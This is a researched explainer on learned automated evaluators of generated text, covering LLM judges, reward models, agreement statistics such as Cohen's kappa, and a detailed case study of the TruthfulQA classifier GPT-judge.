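# Learned automated evaluators of generated text: how reliable they are as metrics, and what happens when generators are optimised against them

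## What is a learned evaluator, and why use one in place of people?

A learned automated evaluator is a model that gives a score or verdict on text written by another model, a job people would otherwise do. The other model, called the generator, might translate sentences, summarise news or answer questions. The evaluator learns its standard of quality from data. Developers either train it on human ratings or give written grading instructions to a model trained more generally on human writing. Researchers and companies use such evaluators to compare generators and to train them.

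*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had to choose the better of two answers to a primary-school sum. The question asked how much Benjamin spent on five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One model answered $115 and another answered $295. The correct total is $280, so a human marker would fail both. GPT-4 chose $295 and called it correct. Its explanation listed the right subtotals ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295. When GPT-4 was given the question without the two answers, it got $280.

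GPT-4 is far behind the models of 2026, which would be unlikely to make this mistake. The failure is still instructive because GPT-4 could solve the problem but accepted a wrong answer anyway. Yet Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a good stand-in for human raters. They had six models answer 80 open-ended questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, and correcting for it can lower the figure substantially. For the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), raw agreement on the same benchmark was on average 38.6 points higher than chance-corrected agreement.

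### Three kinds of evaluator

Some evaluators are models that developers fine-tune on human ratings for one job. COMET, a metric for machine translation, takes the source sentence, the translation and usually a human reference translation, and returns a number. Other evaluators are classifiers, which return a label or a probability. GPT-judge, for example, labels an answer true or false. To grade a different quality, a developer normally needs new ratings and another round of training.

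A reward model is also a trained network, but its score serves as the training signal for a generator. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one a person preferred. They add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. They then train it to give the preferred answer the higher number, on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

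P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. A reward of 3.2 therefore means little unless it is compared with the reward for another answer to the same prompt. Some variants estimate the chance that a solution ends in the right answer, or score each step of the reasoning separately.

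An LLM judge is a general language model given a grading prompt. Zheng and colleagues wrote a grading prompt that asks for an impartial assessment of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model writes a short explanation, then gives a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. Anyone can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt, but they can do so without checking the resulting standard against human ratings for the task.

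These kinds of evaluator overlap. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller chat model to act as a judge, and Lambert treats LLM judges as "generative" reward models. Lambert adds that they tend to score lower than conventional reward models on tests built for reward models.

### Scoring one text or comparing two

An evaluator can score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or compare two answers and pick the better one. Comparison picks up small differences that separate scores may miss. But it takes many more evaluations as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 15 pairs for six systems to 4,950 for a hundred. An LLM judge may also favor whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won twice. Scoring avoids the pairings, but scores are likely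 to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

Either method can work with or without a reference answer. On ten mathematics questions, with the answers shown in both orders, the GPT-4 judge accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. The count fell to 6 when the judge was told to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it was shown a reference solution. The sample is tiny, but the drop is large. GPT-4 had written the reference itself in a separate call, so the improvement required no outside knowledge.

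Often there is no reference to give the evaluator. *Hy-MT3* (2026), which presents a family of translation models, grades them with an LLM judge. The judge uses reference translations on standard test sets but works without them on a newer collection that has none. For open-ended requests, a rubric, meaning a list of specific criteria, can partly replace a reference. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The criteria include whether the response names exactly five and whether each comes from a different culture and period.

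### From word overlap to LLM judges

Automatic scoring is older than learned evaluators. BLEU, introduced for translation in 2002, and ROUGE, introduced for summaries in 2004, count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a human reference. They are fast and apply a fixed rule, but they give low scores to legitimate rewording. For example, "The physician arrived late" and "The doctor came after the appointed time" share only the word "the".

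Trained metrics such as BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, were built to reward meaning instead. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), COMET and a similar metric, MetricX, matched human rankings best, even though neither was fine-tuned on Esperanto. BLEU did little better than chance on translations from Spanish into Esperanto and moderately well in the other direction.

LLM judges began to spread in 2023. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation at four conferences, and had researchers check samples by hand. Fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation declined from 51% to 43%. LLM judges may not have caused this decline, because papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation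 as papers without one, after adjustment for year, task and venue. Older metrics also remained common, with about 95% of papers using some automatic metric and 81.5% of the translation papers reporting BLEU. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, only 254 explicitly compared its verdicts with human ones.

All of these methods are still in use in 2026, and LLM judges are now used well beyond chat. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes how their use grew rapidly over two years in clinical decision support, medical question answering and medical education. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, uses an automated rater to mark each piece of work against a list of pass/fail criteria.

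### What human evaluation costs, and where it is weak

The most obvious reason to replace people is cost. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Prices vary with the work. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, for example, paid experts $10 to score a set of nine texts.

Delay may matter more to a developer who wants to test a new version every day. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) notes that human evaluation of just 100 samples per model can take weeks. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from real occupations, experts needed over an hour on average for each comparison, so a single pass over its 220 public tasks takes more than 220 hours of expert time. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues cite recent findings that a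 simple LLM grader with a rubric can be orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than even non-expert human graders. They built the harness because such graders have known reliability problems.

People also disagree, and how much depends heavily on the question. The GDPval experts, who ranked whole pieces of work, agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an experimental automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. On MKA's narrow pass/fail criteria, human raters agreed 99.8% of the time and the automated rater matched them on 96.2%. These figures don't show that MKA's rater is better than GDPval's grader, because it is easier to agree on whether a report contains a particular figure than on which report is better.

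Human evaluations are also hard to repeat. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 papers on long-form text generation for 20 details that affect whether another team could reproduce their human evaluations. The median paper reported seven, even though any mention counted. The most common number of annotators was three. Among papers with more than one annotator, about half reported how well the annotators agreed, and no paper used a power analysis (a calculation of how many samples a study needs) to set its sample size. These weaknesses give only limited support to automation, because learned evaluators are themselves checked against human verdicts, and Mei and colleagues argue that a poorly documented human study is a poor test of an evaluator.

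### Measuring a generator and optimising one

Evaluators have two uses that call for different kinds of trust. One is measurement, where the evaluator scores a generator's answers but has no influence on how they are written. To find out which of two chatbots is better, for example, a team can collect answers from both and compare the average scores.

In optimisation, the evaluator's scores influence the output. The simplest method, best-of-n, generates several answers to a question, say 16, and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, often over thousands of rounds. Rubrics have extended this kind of training to requests with no single checkable answer.

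The same evaluator, even with the same prompt, can be used to measure a generator or to optimise it, but its mistakes have different effects. In measurement, they affect the score only as often as the generator's ordinary answers happen to trigger them. Optimisation selects for whatever scores well, including answers that the evaluator overrates, and with enough optimisation the score can keep rising while quality falls. Developers can easily start optimising without noticing. A developer who tries twenty system prompts and keeps the one with the best judge score is optimising, even if they call it evaluation.

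### Item, system, proxy, bias, variance, validity

An item-level result is an evaluator's score for one text, such as 60 for translation 17. A system-level result is the evaluator's average score over many texts from one generator, such as 82 for system A and 79 for system B. An evaluator can do well at one level and badly at the other, so the Hy-MT3 team tested its judge with separate statistics for each.

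A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one somebody wants, as an exam mark stands in for knowledge. An evaluator's score is a proxy for human judgement of quality.

Bias is error that remains no matter how many items an evaluator scores. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), several models marked 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked, on rubric items worth 100 points in total. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol marked 48.1 points lower than the assistants on average, and marking another thousand similar projects would not be expected to close the gap. Its marks still correlated with theirs at 0.61. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, which marked 50 of the projects, came closest to the assistants' average, at only 6.3 points lower, but it was the worst of the seven graders at telling strong projects from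 weak ones, with a correlation of 0.46.

An evaluator's bias can change the ranking of generators only if it affects their scores by different amounts, which is called differential bias. For example, if an evaluator scores one generator 10 points too low and another 2 points too low, a true 5-point lead for the first becomes a 3-point deficit.

Variance is how much a result would change with another sample of items, raters or runs. Suppose two chatbots are equally good and an evaluator compares them on 100 questions without ties. Chance alone will often give one of them 45 or 55 wins. With 10,000 questions, the typical deviation from an even split shrinks from five percentage points to half a point. Averaging over raters also reduces variance, but it may not reduce bias. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the average of three LLM judges correlated with the average of three humans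 at 0.78, while pairs of individual humans correlated at about 0.71. Part of that difference comes from the averaging. The LLM panel's scores were still 0.21 points lower than the human scores on average.

Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Human raters do have biases, but if the rule is roughly right, replacing them with a model reduces noise, which more data would also reduce, and increases bias, which more data won't fix.

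Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Grading essays by word count would give the same result every time but would be a poor test of writing. The same judge's scores can also be valid for one quality but not for another. In a hand-checked set of 70 papers, Yang and colleagues found that LLM judges' scores for overall quality had moderately high median correlations with human scores, while the medians for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4.

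## What does a figure such as "90% agreement with humans" mean?

Taken literally, the figure means that an evaluator and a human gave the same verdict on 90 of every 100 items, a share called raw agreement. Whether 90% is impressive depends on how often a careless evaluator, and a second person, would have agreed with the same human on those items.

### Agreement beyond chance

How good 90% agreement is depends on how often the human gives each verdict. Suppose a person marks 1,000 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable. If they accept 500, an evaluator that matches 900 of the verdicts is doing well, since coin flips would match about 500. If they accept 900, a program that always prints "acceptable" also reaches 90%, even though it never catches a bad answer.

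Cohen's kappa separates these cases. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, if both raters kept their own label frequencies but handed the labels out at random. To find p_e, multiply the two raters' shares of each label and add the products. For the program that accepts everything, p_e is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. That equals its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative one. All three evaluators in this table have 90% raw agreement:

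| Human verdicts on 1,000 answers | What the evaluator does | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 acceptable, 500 not | Makes 50 errors of each kind | 50% | 0.80 |
| 900 acceptable, 100 not | Rejects 100, half of them correctly | 82% | 0.44 |
| 900 acceptable, 100 not | Accepts everything | 90% | 0 |

Because chance agreement, p_e, depends on how common each label is, the same evaluator can get a very different kappa on a test set with a different balance of labels. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes) describes an extreme case. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and its standard loading program always put the better answer in position A. Since the correct label was always "A", chance agreement equalled raw agreement for any judge, and even one that was right 95% of the time would have had a kappa of 0. With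 the positions shuffled, kappas on the same pairs ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, whereas plain kappa treats both disagreements as equal. For two raters and unordered labels, the two measures are nearly equal. Like kappa, alpha depends on how common each label is.

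Correlation, unlike agreement, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and Spearman's uses their ranks. Both will be a perfect 1 for an evaluator that always scores two points below a person. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an evaluator that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. It could have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. Scoring too low in this way may not change a ranking, but it matters a great deal if there is a pass mark.

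The intraclass correlation falls when one rater is consistently harsher than another. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used it to compare twelve graduate students with six language models on 150 items, which everyone scored on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Pooled over all the tasks, the models' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. An agreement figure therefore depends partly on the grading scale, which has nothing to do with how well the evaluator understands the text.

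### What happens to ties

When raters compare two answers, they can often call a tie, and researchers often drop the ties before they compute agreement, which can raise the figure considerably. In *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025), which presents tests for Southeast Asian languages, GPT-4o agreed with human evaluators 91.3% of the time without ties and 64.9% with them. Two random judges would agree 50% of the time without ties and 33.3% with them. Correcting for those rates gives about 0.83 and 0.47, so chance explains only part of the drop. The rest comes from close calls, which are hard to agree on and which the higher figure leaves out.

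On MT-Bench, the set of questions that Zheng and colleagues used, GPT-4 agrees with the human raters 85% of the time when ties are excluded and 66% when they are counted. Counting ties also lowers the raters' agreement with one another, to 63%.

Ties also cause trouble when an evaluator gives numerical scores, because two answers rarely get exactly the same score. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, people expressed no clear preference in about 30% of 4,270 annotations. On the rest, the automated judge picked the same side as the person 72.4% of the time. When the researchers counted ties as a third verdict, using three different rules for how close two scores had to be to count as a tie, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, with kappa between 0.25 and 0.28. The 72.4% is useful for judging which of two clearly different figures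 is better, while the lower numbers are more relevant to whether there is any difference at all.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind in March and April 2026, with 21 LLM judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. They measured agreement on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and on 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. They also used 350 items from JudgeBench, where the labels mark the objectively correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They suppressed most of the judges' built-in reasoning to keep the conditions comparable, so some models may do better in normal use.

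On MT-Bench the highest kappa was 0.511, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose raw agreement was 0.849. The lowest kappa was 0.376. Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap between the two measures to chance agreement of about one third, as in a three-way choice between A, B and a tie. But the arithmetic doesn't work. With p_e = 1/3, a raw agreement of 0.849 gives

κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77

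To bring kappa down to 0.511, chance agreement would have to be about 69%.

Ties probably explain most of the difference. The raw figure excludes every comparison that the human called a tie. If kappa includes those comparisons, the two numbers describe different sets of items. Suppose a fifth of the human verdicts are ties, and the judge never calls a tie but picks A and B equally often. Its agreement over all items is then 67.9%, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached with ties included. Chance agreement is 40%, which gives a kappa of 0.47, well inside the range of the 21 judges' kappas.

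This is a guess, because Norman and colleagues do not state which items they used for kappa. It also does not explain the result on JudgeBench, where one answer is always correct and the labels should include no ties. With chance agreement of one half, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.964 should give a kappa of about 0.93, but the reported value is 0.841. On RewardBench, the same calculation gives 0.91, close to the reported 0.898. Perhaps the judge's own ties count towards raw agreement or kappa, but not both. In any case, the average gap of 38.6 points on MT-Bench is not a good estimate of how much agreement comes from chance.

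The changes in rank are easier to interpret. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between two of the three benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three.

Some of this movement in rank means little, because neighbouring judges' kappas on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 on average. Norman and colleagues report no margins of error, and fifth place is hardly distinguishable from tenth. But on JudgeBench, Llama's kappa was 0.283 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.875, a difference too large to blame on noise. A judge can be about as good as others at predicting which answer people like and far worse at recognising which answer is right, so a team that needs a judge for mathematics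 would learn very little from its agreement figure on chat.

### How well would another person do?

A judge's kappa of 0.5 is best compared with how closely people agree on the same material. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that human raters on MT-Bench agreed with one another 82.7% of the time, with an alpha of only 0.478. As far as two separate analyses can be compared, the best judges of 2026 agree with the human raters about as closely as the raters agree with each other. Disagreement among people is therefore much of the reason the judges' kappas are low on this benchmark.

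An evaluator can agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other, if its judgements are less noisy than a single person's. The agreement between humans, which researchers often call a ceiling for the evaluator, is therefore not a strict limit. Suppose each rater recognises the better of two answers 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two raters then agree on 68% of the items, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. A perfect evaluator would agree with each of them on 80%.

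A figure of 90% can also be disappointing if humans agree with each other much more often than that. In *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants, two experts checked whether about 400 responses had filled in the details of a request correctly. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one expert on 90.4% of verdicts and with the other on 93.6%, while the experts agreed with each other on 96.8%. The benchmark's developers considered these rates comparable, but GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the experts two to three times as often as they disagreed with each other.

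Han and colleagues' benchmark compares how well models agree with people to how well people agree with each other. Three trained annotators and 54 language models graded 1,994 answers against a reference answer, giving no credit, half credit or full credit. The annotators agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of them also agreed with the annotators, as measured by kappa, at least about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call 23 of these "human-like" and the other four, which agreed with the annotators unusually well, "super-consistent". They leave open whether those four models are more accurate than a person or miss subtleties over which people reasonably differ.

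The distinction between super-consistent and human-like models deserves little weight because it depends on the spread of only three kappas, one for each pair of annotators. A model with a kappa of 0.804 counts as super-consistent, while another with 0.806 counts as human-like. The result for the top model may be more useful. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had the highest kappa of the 54, at 0.813, but came last of 21 on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' study. A likely reason is that checking an answer against a reference is much easier than finding out which of two solutions to a hard problem is correct.

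The variation is just as wide across other tasks. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-rated items, and tested 11 models on it. GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28 on tasks with categories, and its average Spearman correlation was 0.50 on tasks with graded scores. Where a dataset had several raters per item, they estimated a ceiling from how well one rater's answers matched the combined answers. GPT-4o nearly reached it when checking summaries for factual consistency (0.72 against 0.74) and exceeded it on generated recipes (0.78 against 0.65). On one set of conversations rated for safety, its kappa was −0.24, against a ceiling of 0.27.

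The models Bavaresco and colleagues tested are old by now, but two patterns in their results are worth checking for when validating a newer judge. On graded tasks, every model's scores correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is what most developers want to evaluate.

### A fair comparison with people

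Researchers can easily make an evaluator look better than a person by accident. They usually combine several human ratings into one label, by majority vote or by taking the median, and compare the evaluator with that label, which is less noisy than any one person's rating. With three of the imaginary raters who are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. An evaluator that is also right 80% of the time will match the majority on 74% of items, while the raters match each other on only 68%. The evaluator therefore looks more accurate than the raters, even though it is no better than any of them.

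*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by giving people the same target, comparing each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. It used three software engineering benchmarks in which people had rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code. The best judges from the original studies all scored below the human baseline overall. Three stronger models from 2026 and two systems that combine several models brought no consistent improvement.

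He and colleagues also examined the claim that judges outperform people on the most disputed items. When items are selected because certain raters disagreed about them, those raters will necessarily agree poorly on them, while an outsider isn't put at the same disadvantage. To test this, they put a human rater in the judge's place and let the other raters determine which code summaries were disputed. On whether a summary covered the right content, the human showed the same kind of apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo.

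*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison with another person into a statistical test. The test takes three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel gets worse. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may grow by at most a tenth. If three people have an alpha of 0.60, for example, the mixed panel needs an alpha of at least 0.56. The check is repeated on many random resamples of the items, and the model passes if at least about 95% of them stay within the limit. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced an earlier version, which required the same people to rate every item. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used do not meet that version's requirements.

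Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. The datasets included images, audio and video as well as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, but results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61.

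One dataset, of small photographs, also had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But a pass means little when people barely agree. In simulations, even random labels began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, because there was almost no agreement for them to reduce. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below that threshold.

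### When the human verdict is in doubt

All of these measures take human ratings as the standard, but those ratings can be wrong. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree because they share the same biases. A high agreement figure alone can't distinguish shared bias from accurate judgement.

Human evaluations can also contradict each other. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, examined three published evaluations, each of which other teams had repeated twice under closely matched conditions. In each case, one repetition confirmed the original and the other didn't. For meeting summaries, the systems' average scores in one repetition had a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores, and those in the other had a correlation of 0.01. Huidrom and Belz gave the same tasks to twelve different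 groups of language models, whose scores agreed with the original and the repetition that confirmed it. On the meeting summaries, the groups' scores had correlations of between 0.89 and 0.97 with the original, and all had correlations close to zero with the repetition that didn't confirm it.

A judge would have looked useless if a developer had validated it against the dissenting repetition alone. Huidrom and Belz suspect that the dissenting results came from data-processing mistakes, such as scores that were matched to the wrong texts or had their signs reversed. That is plausible, but the models' agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it appears. The twelve groups drew on only eight models, which may share errors, and the evaluations compared only three to seven systems, which makes a high correlation more likely to occur by chance. The results for the grammar of basketball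 reports were also less clear. A disagreement of this kind seems to be a good reason to recheck the human data, but it doesn't prove that the people were wrong.

Raters sometimes disagree without anyone being wrong, because more than one rating is defensible. A comment might be toxic if it is sincere and harmless if it is a joke. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the usual instruction to pick one label hides this. Suppose the human raters and a judge all consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a certain comment. If they must choose one label, the people might pick "not toxic" and the judge "toxic". Their recorded labels would then disagree completely, although they all see the comment the same way. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the recorded labels don't show which other labels the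 raters considered reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people and judges for every label they consider reasonable, and comparing those sets. The usual method compares single forced choices. They tested both methods with eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, and found the largest gap between the selected judges on a task about toxic comments. The usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second worst, while comparing sets of reasonable labels ranked Mistral Small first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small.

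Their method lets whoever uses the judge decide how to treat unclear cases. A moderator might remove a comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, while a researcher might count only comments that are toxic on every reasonable reading. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the sets of reasonable labels cannot in general be recovered from forced-choice ratings, so existing ratings of this kind can't support both uses. The exception is a task whose options already cover the unclear cases, such as a yes-or-no question with a "maybe" option that raters are told to choose whenever both answers are reasonable.

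## How did one evaluator, GPT-judge, perform in practice?

GPT-judge is a classifier that labels answers to one fixed set of questions as true or false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced both and published unusually full results for GPT-judge. The results cover 14 language models, one of which was also tested with five extra prompts, for a total of 19 systems. Researchers adopted GPT-judge, but other evaluators replaced it after OpenAI shut down the model it was built on.

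### The questions and the human labels

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a myth or misconception. For example, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck when asked what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. A model could score 100% by giving that reply to every question, so Lin and colleagues also measured whether answers were informative, and trained a second classifier, GPT-info, to predict that.

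For their main results, Lin and colleagues graded the answers themselves, without knowing which system had written each one. They gave every answer one of 13 labels with a fixed score between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for "mostly true" and 0.1 for "mixed true/false", and counted 0.5 or more as true. An outside checker, who saw one true and one false reference answer to each of 100 questions, disagreed with them about which was true on 7% of the questions. They attributed some of this to haste, and estimated that people who had read their instructions would dispute between 2% and 6% of the questions. GPT-judge was therefore learning the judgement of three particular people, which was usually but not always correct.

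### How GPT-judge was built and tested

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on about 6,900 true and false reference answers that they had written, and about 15,500 answers from the 19 systems, with the human labels. The resulting classifier takes a question and an answer, without any reference answers. Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes" as the verdict on whether the answer is true.

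To test how well GPT-judge would perform on a new model, TruthfulQA grouped the systems into four families: GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J, GPT-2 and UnifiedQA. For each family, it trained a separate judge on answers from the other three, then compared that judge's labels for the held-out family with the human labels. The final GPT-judge was trained on answers from all four.

The answers in this test came from a different source, but the questions were the same. Every judge had already been trained on all 817 questions and their reference answers, which Lin and colleagues considered fair because GPT-judge would only be used on those questions. This makes the task much easier than general fact-checking. About 80% of the answers the judges graded were close in meaning to a reference answer.

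### Accuracy on single answers

Lin and colleagues report in their main text that GPT-judge is 90–96% accurate. In the full results for 19 systems, its accuracy ranged from 79.8% to 96.2% and averaged 89.9%, and it was below 90% for nine of them. The 90–96% range roughly matches the results for the largest model in each family with its standard prompt, where accuracy was between 91.1% and 96.2%.

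The table shows eight of the systems. The second column gives the accuracy of a program that marks every answer false.

| System | Accuracy of "all false" | Accuracy of GPT-judge | True according to people | True according to GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, default prompt | 79.6% | 96.2% | 20.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3 175B, helpful prompt | 41.9% | 95.1% | 58.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-3 175B, harmful prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
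| GPT-3 175B, long-form prompt | 64.3% | 79.8% | 35.7% | 40.5% |
| GPT-3 350M | 63.2% | 90.2% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 62.1% | 90.6% | 37.9% | 37.8% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 60.0% | 89.6% | 40.0% | 40.4% |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 42.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% | 63.2% |

The accuracies come from the held-out judges. The scores in the last column probably do too, although Lin and colleagues do not say. The paper's chart of GPT-judge's scores uses held-out judges, and a judge trained on a system's own labelled answers would be unlikely to miss that system's score by five points.

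The harmful prompt gives GPT-3 examples of a conspiracy theorist's answers to imitate, and people marked only 12.5% of the resulting answers true. Marking every answer false would therefore be right 87.5% of the time. GPT-judge's accuracy of 93.6% is only 6.1 points higher, although that removes about half of the errors. With the default prompt, its accuracy of 96.2% is a gain of 16.6 points. If the last column does come from the held-out judges, kappa is about 0.70 for the harmful prompt and 0.88 for the default one, a much wider gap than the one between the raw accuracies.

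Lin and colleagues also tried three simpler metrics, based on ROUGE, BLEURT and a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, which measure whether an answer is more similar to the nearest true reference or the nearest false one. On the harmful prompt, all three did worse than marking every answer false. GPT-judge did better than all three on every system.

GPT-judge did less well on answers written by a person. Lin and colleagues had someone answer 250 of the questions, and judged 94% of the answers true. GPT-judge agreed with their labels 89.5% of the time, whereas marking every answer true would have scored 94%. It made about 26 errors, and since only about 15 of the answers were false, at least 11 of the errors must have been true answers that it rejected. Its training data contained no answers from this person and came mostly from systems that were usually wrong.

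### Scores for whole systems

GPT-judge was better at estimating how often a system's answers were truthful than its accuracy on single answers would suggest. For GPT-3 175B with the default prompt, it misjudged about 31 of the 817 answers, but its overall score was only 0.2 points from the human score because it marked untruthful answers as truthful about as often as the reverse. For 17 of the 19 systems, its score was within 2.2 points of the human score.

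GPT-judge also ranked the different sizes of model within each family in the same order as people did, so it would have led to the paper's best-known finding, that larger models were generally less truthful. Across all 19 systems, it agreed with people on the order of 165 of the 171 possible pairs.

Three of the six reversals involve the long-form prompt, which asks GPT-3 to answer as part of a blog post. People scored it at 35.7% and GPT-judge at 40.5%, which put it ahead of GPT-3 350M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, all of which people had rated higher. GPT-judge put it only 0.1 points ahead of GPT-Neo 2.7B, a difference of about one answer, but people had put it 4.3 points behind.

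Two more reversals are at the top of the ranking. People rated GPT-3 with the helpful prompt most truthful, at 58.1%, practically tied with the smallest UnifiedQA model at 58.0%. GPT-judge put the UnifiedQA model six points ahead and the helpful prompt third. A developer relying on GPT-judge would have chosen the UnifiedQA model as the most truthful, even though people found only 8% of its answers both true and informative, compared with 21.4% for GPT-3 with the helpful prompt.

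These are cases of differential bias, because GPT-judge overrated two systems by about five points and scored the other 17 much more accurately.

### Long and qualified answers

Lin and colleagues noticed that GPT-judge struggled with answers of several sentences, which were rare in its training data. It tended to misjudge answers that were qualified, indirect or very detailed, or that mixed true statements with false ones. One long-form answer named the Loch Ness Monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, then added "I'm kidding" and gave the Atlantic salmon instead, and GPT-judge marked it false. It also rejected the human participant's answer that ugly ducklings grow up to be swans in Hans Christian Andersen's fictional tale.

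Lin and colleagues print four of GPT-judge's mistakes, and all four are true answers that it marked false. These examples are misleading about the long-form prompt. The overall score went up there, so GPT-judge must have accepted more false answers than it rejected true ones. If the accuracy and the score come from the same judge, it accepted roughly 100 false answers and rejected roughly 60 true ones.

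GPT-info had a related weakness in that it strongly tended to label longer answers as informative. On the long-form prompt, its accuracy was 86.2%, slightly below the 87.0% achieved by labelling every answer informative.

### Why WebGPT went back to human graders

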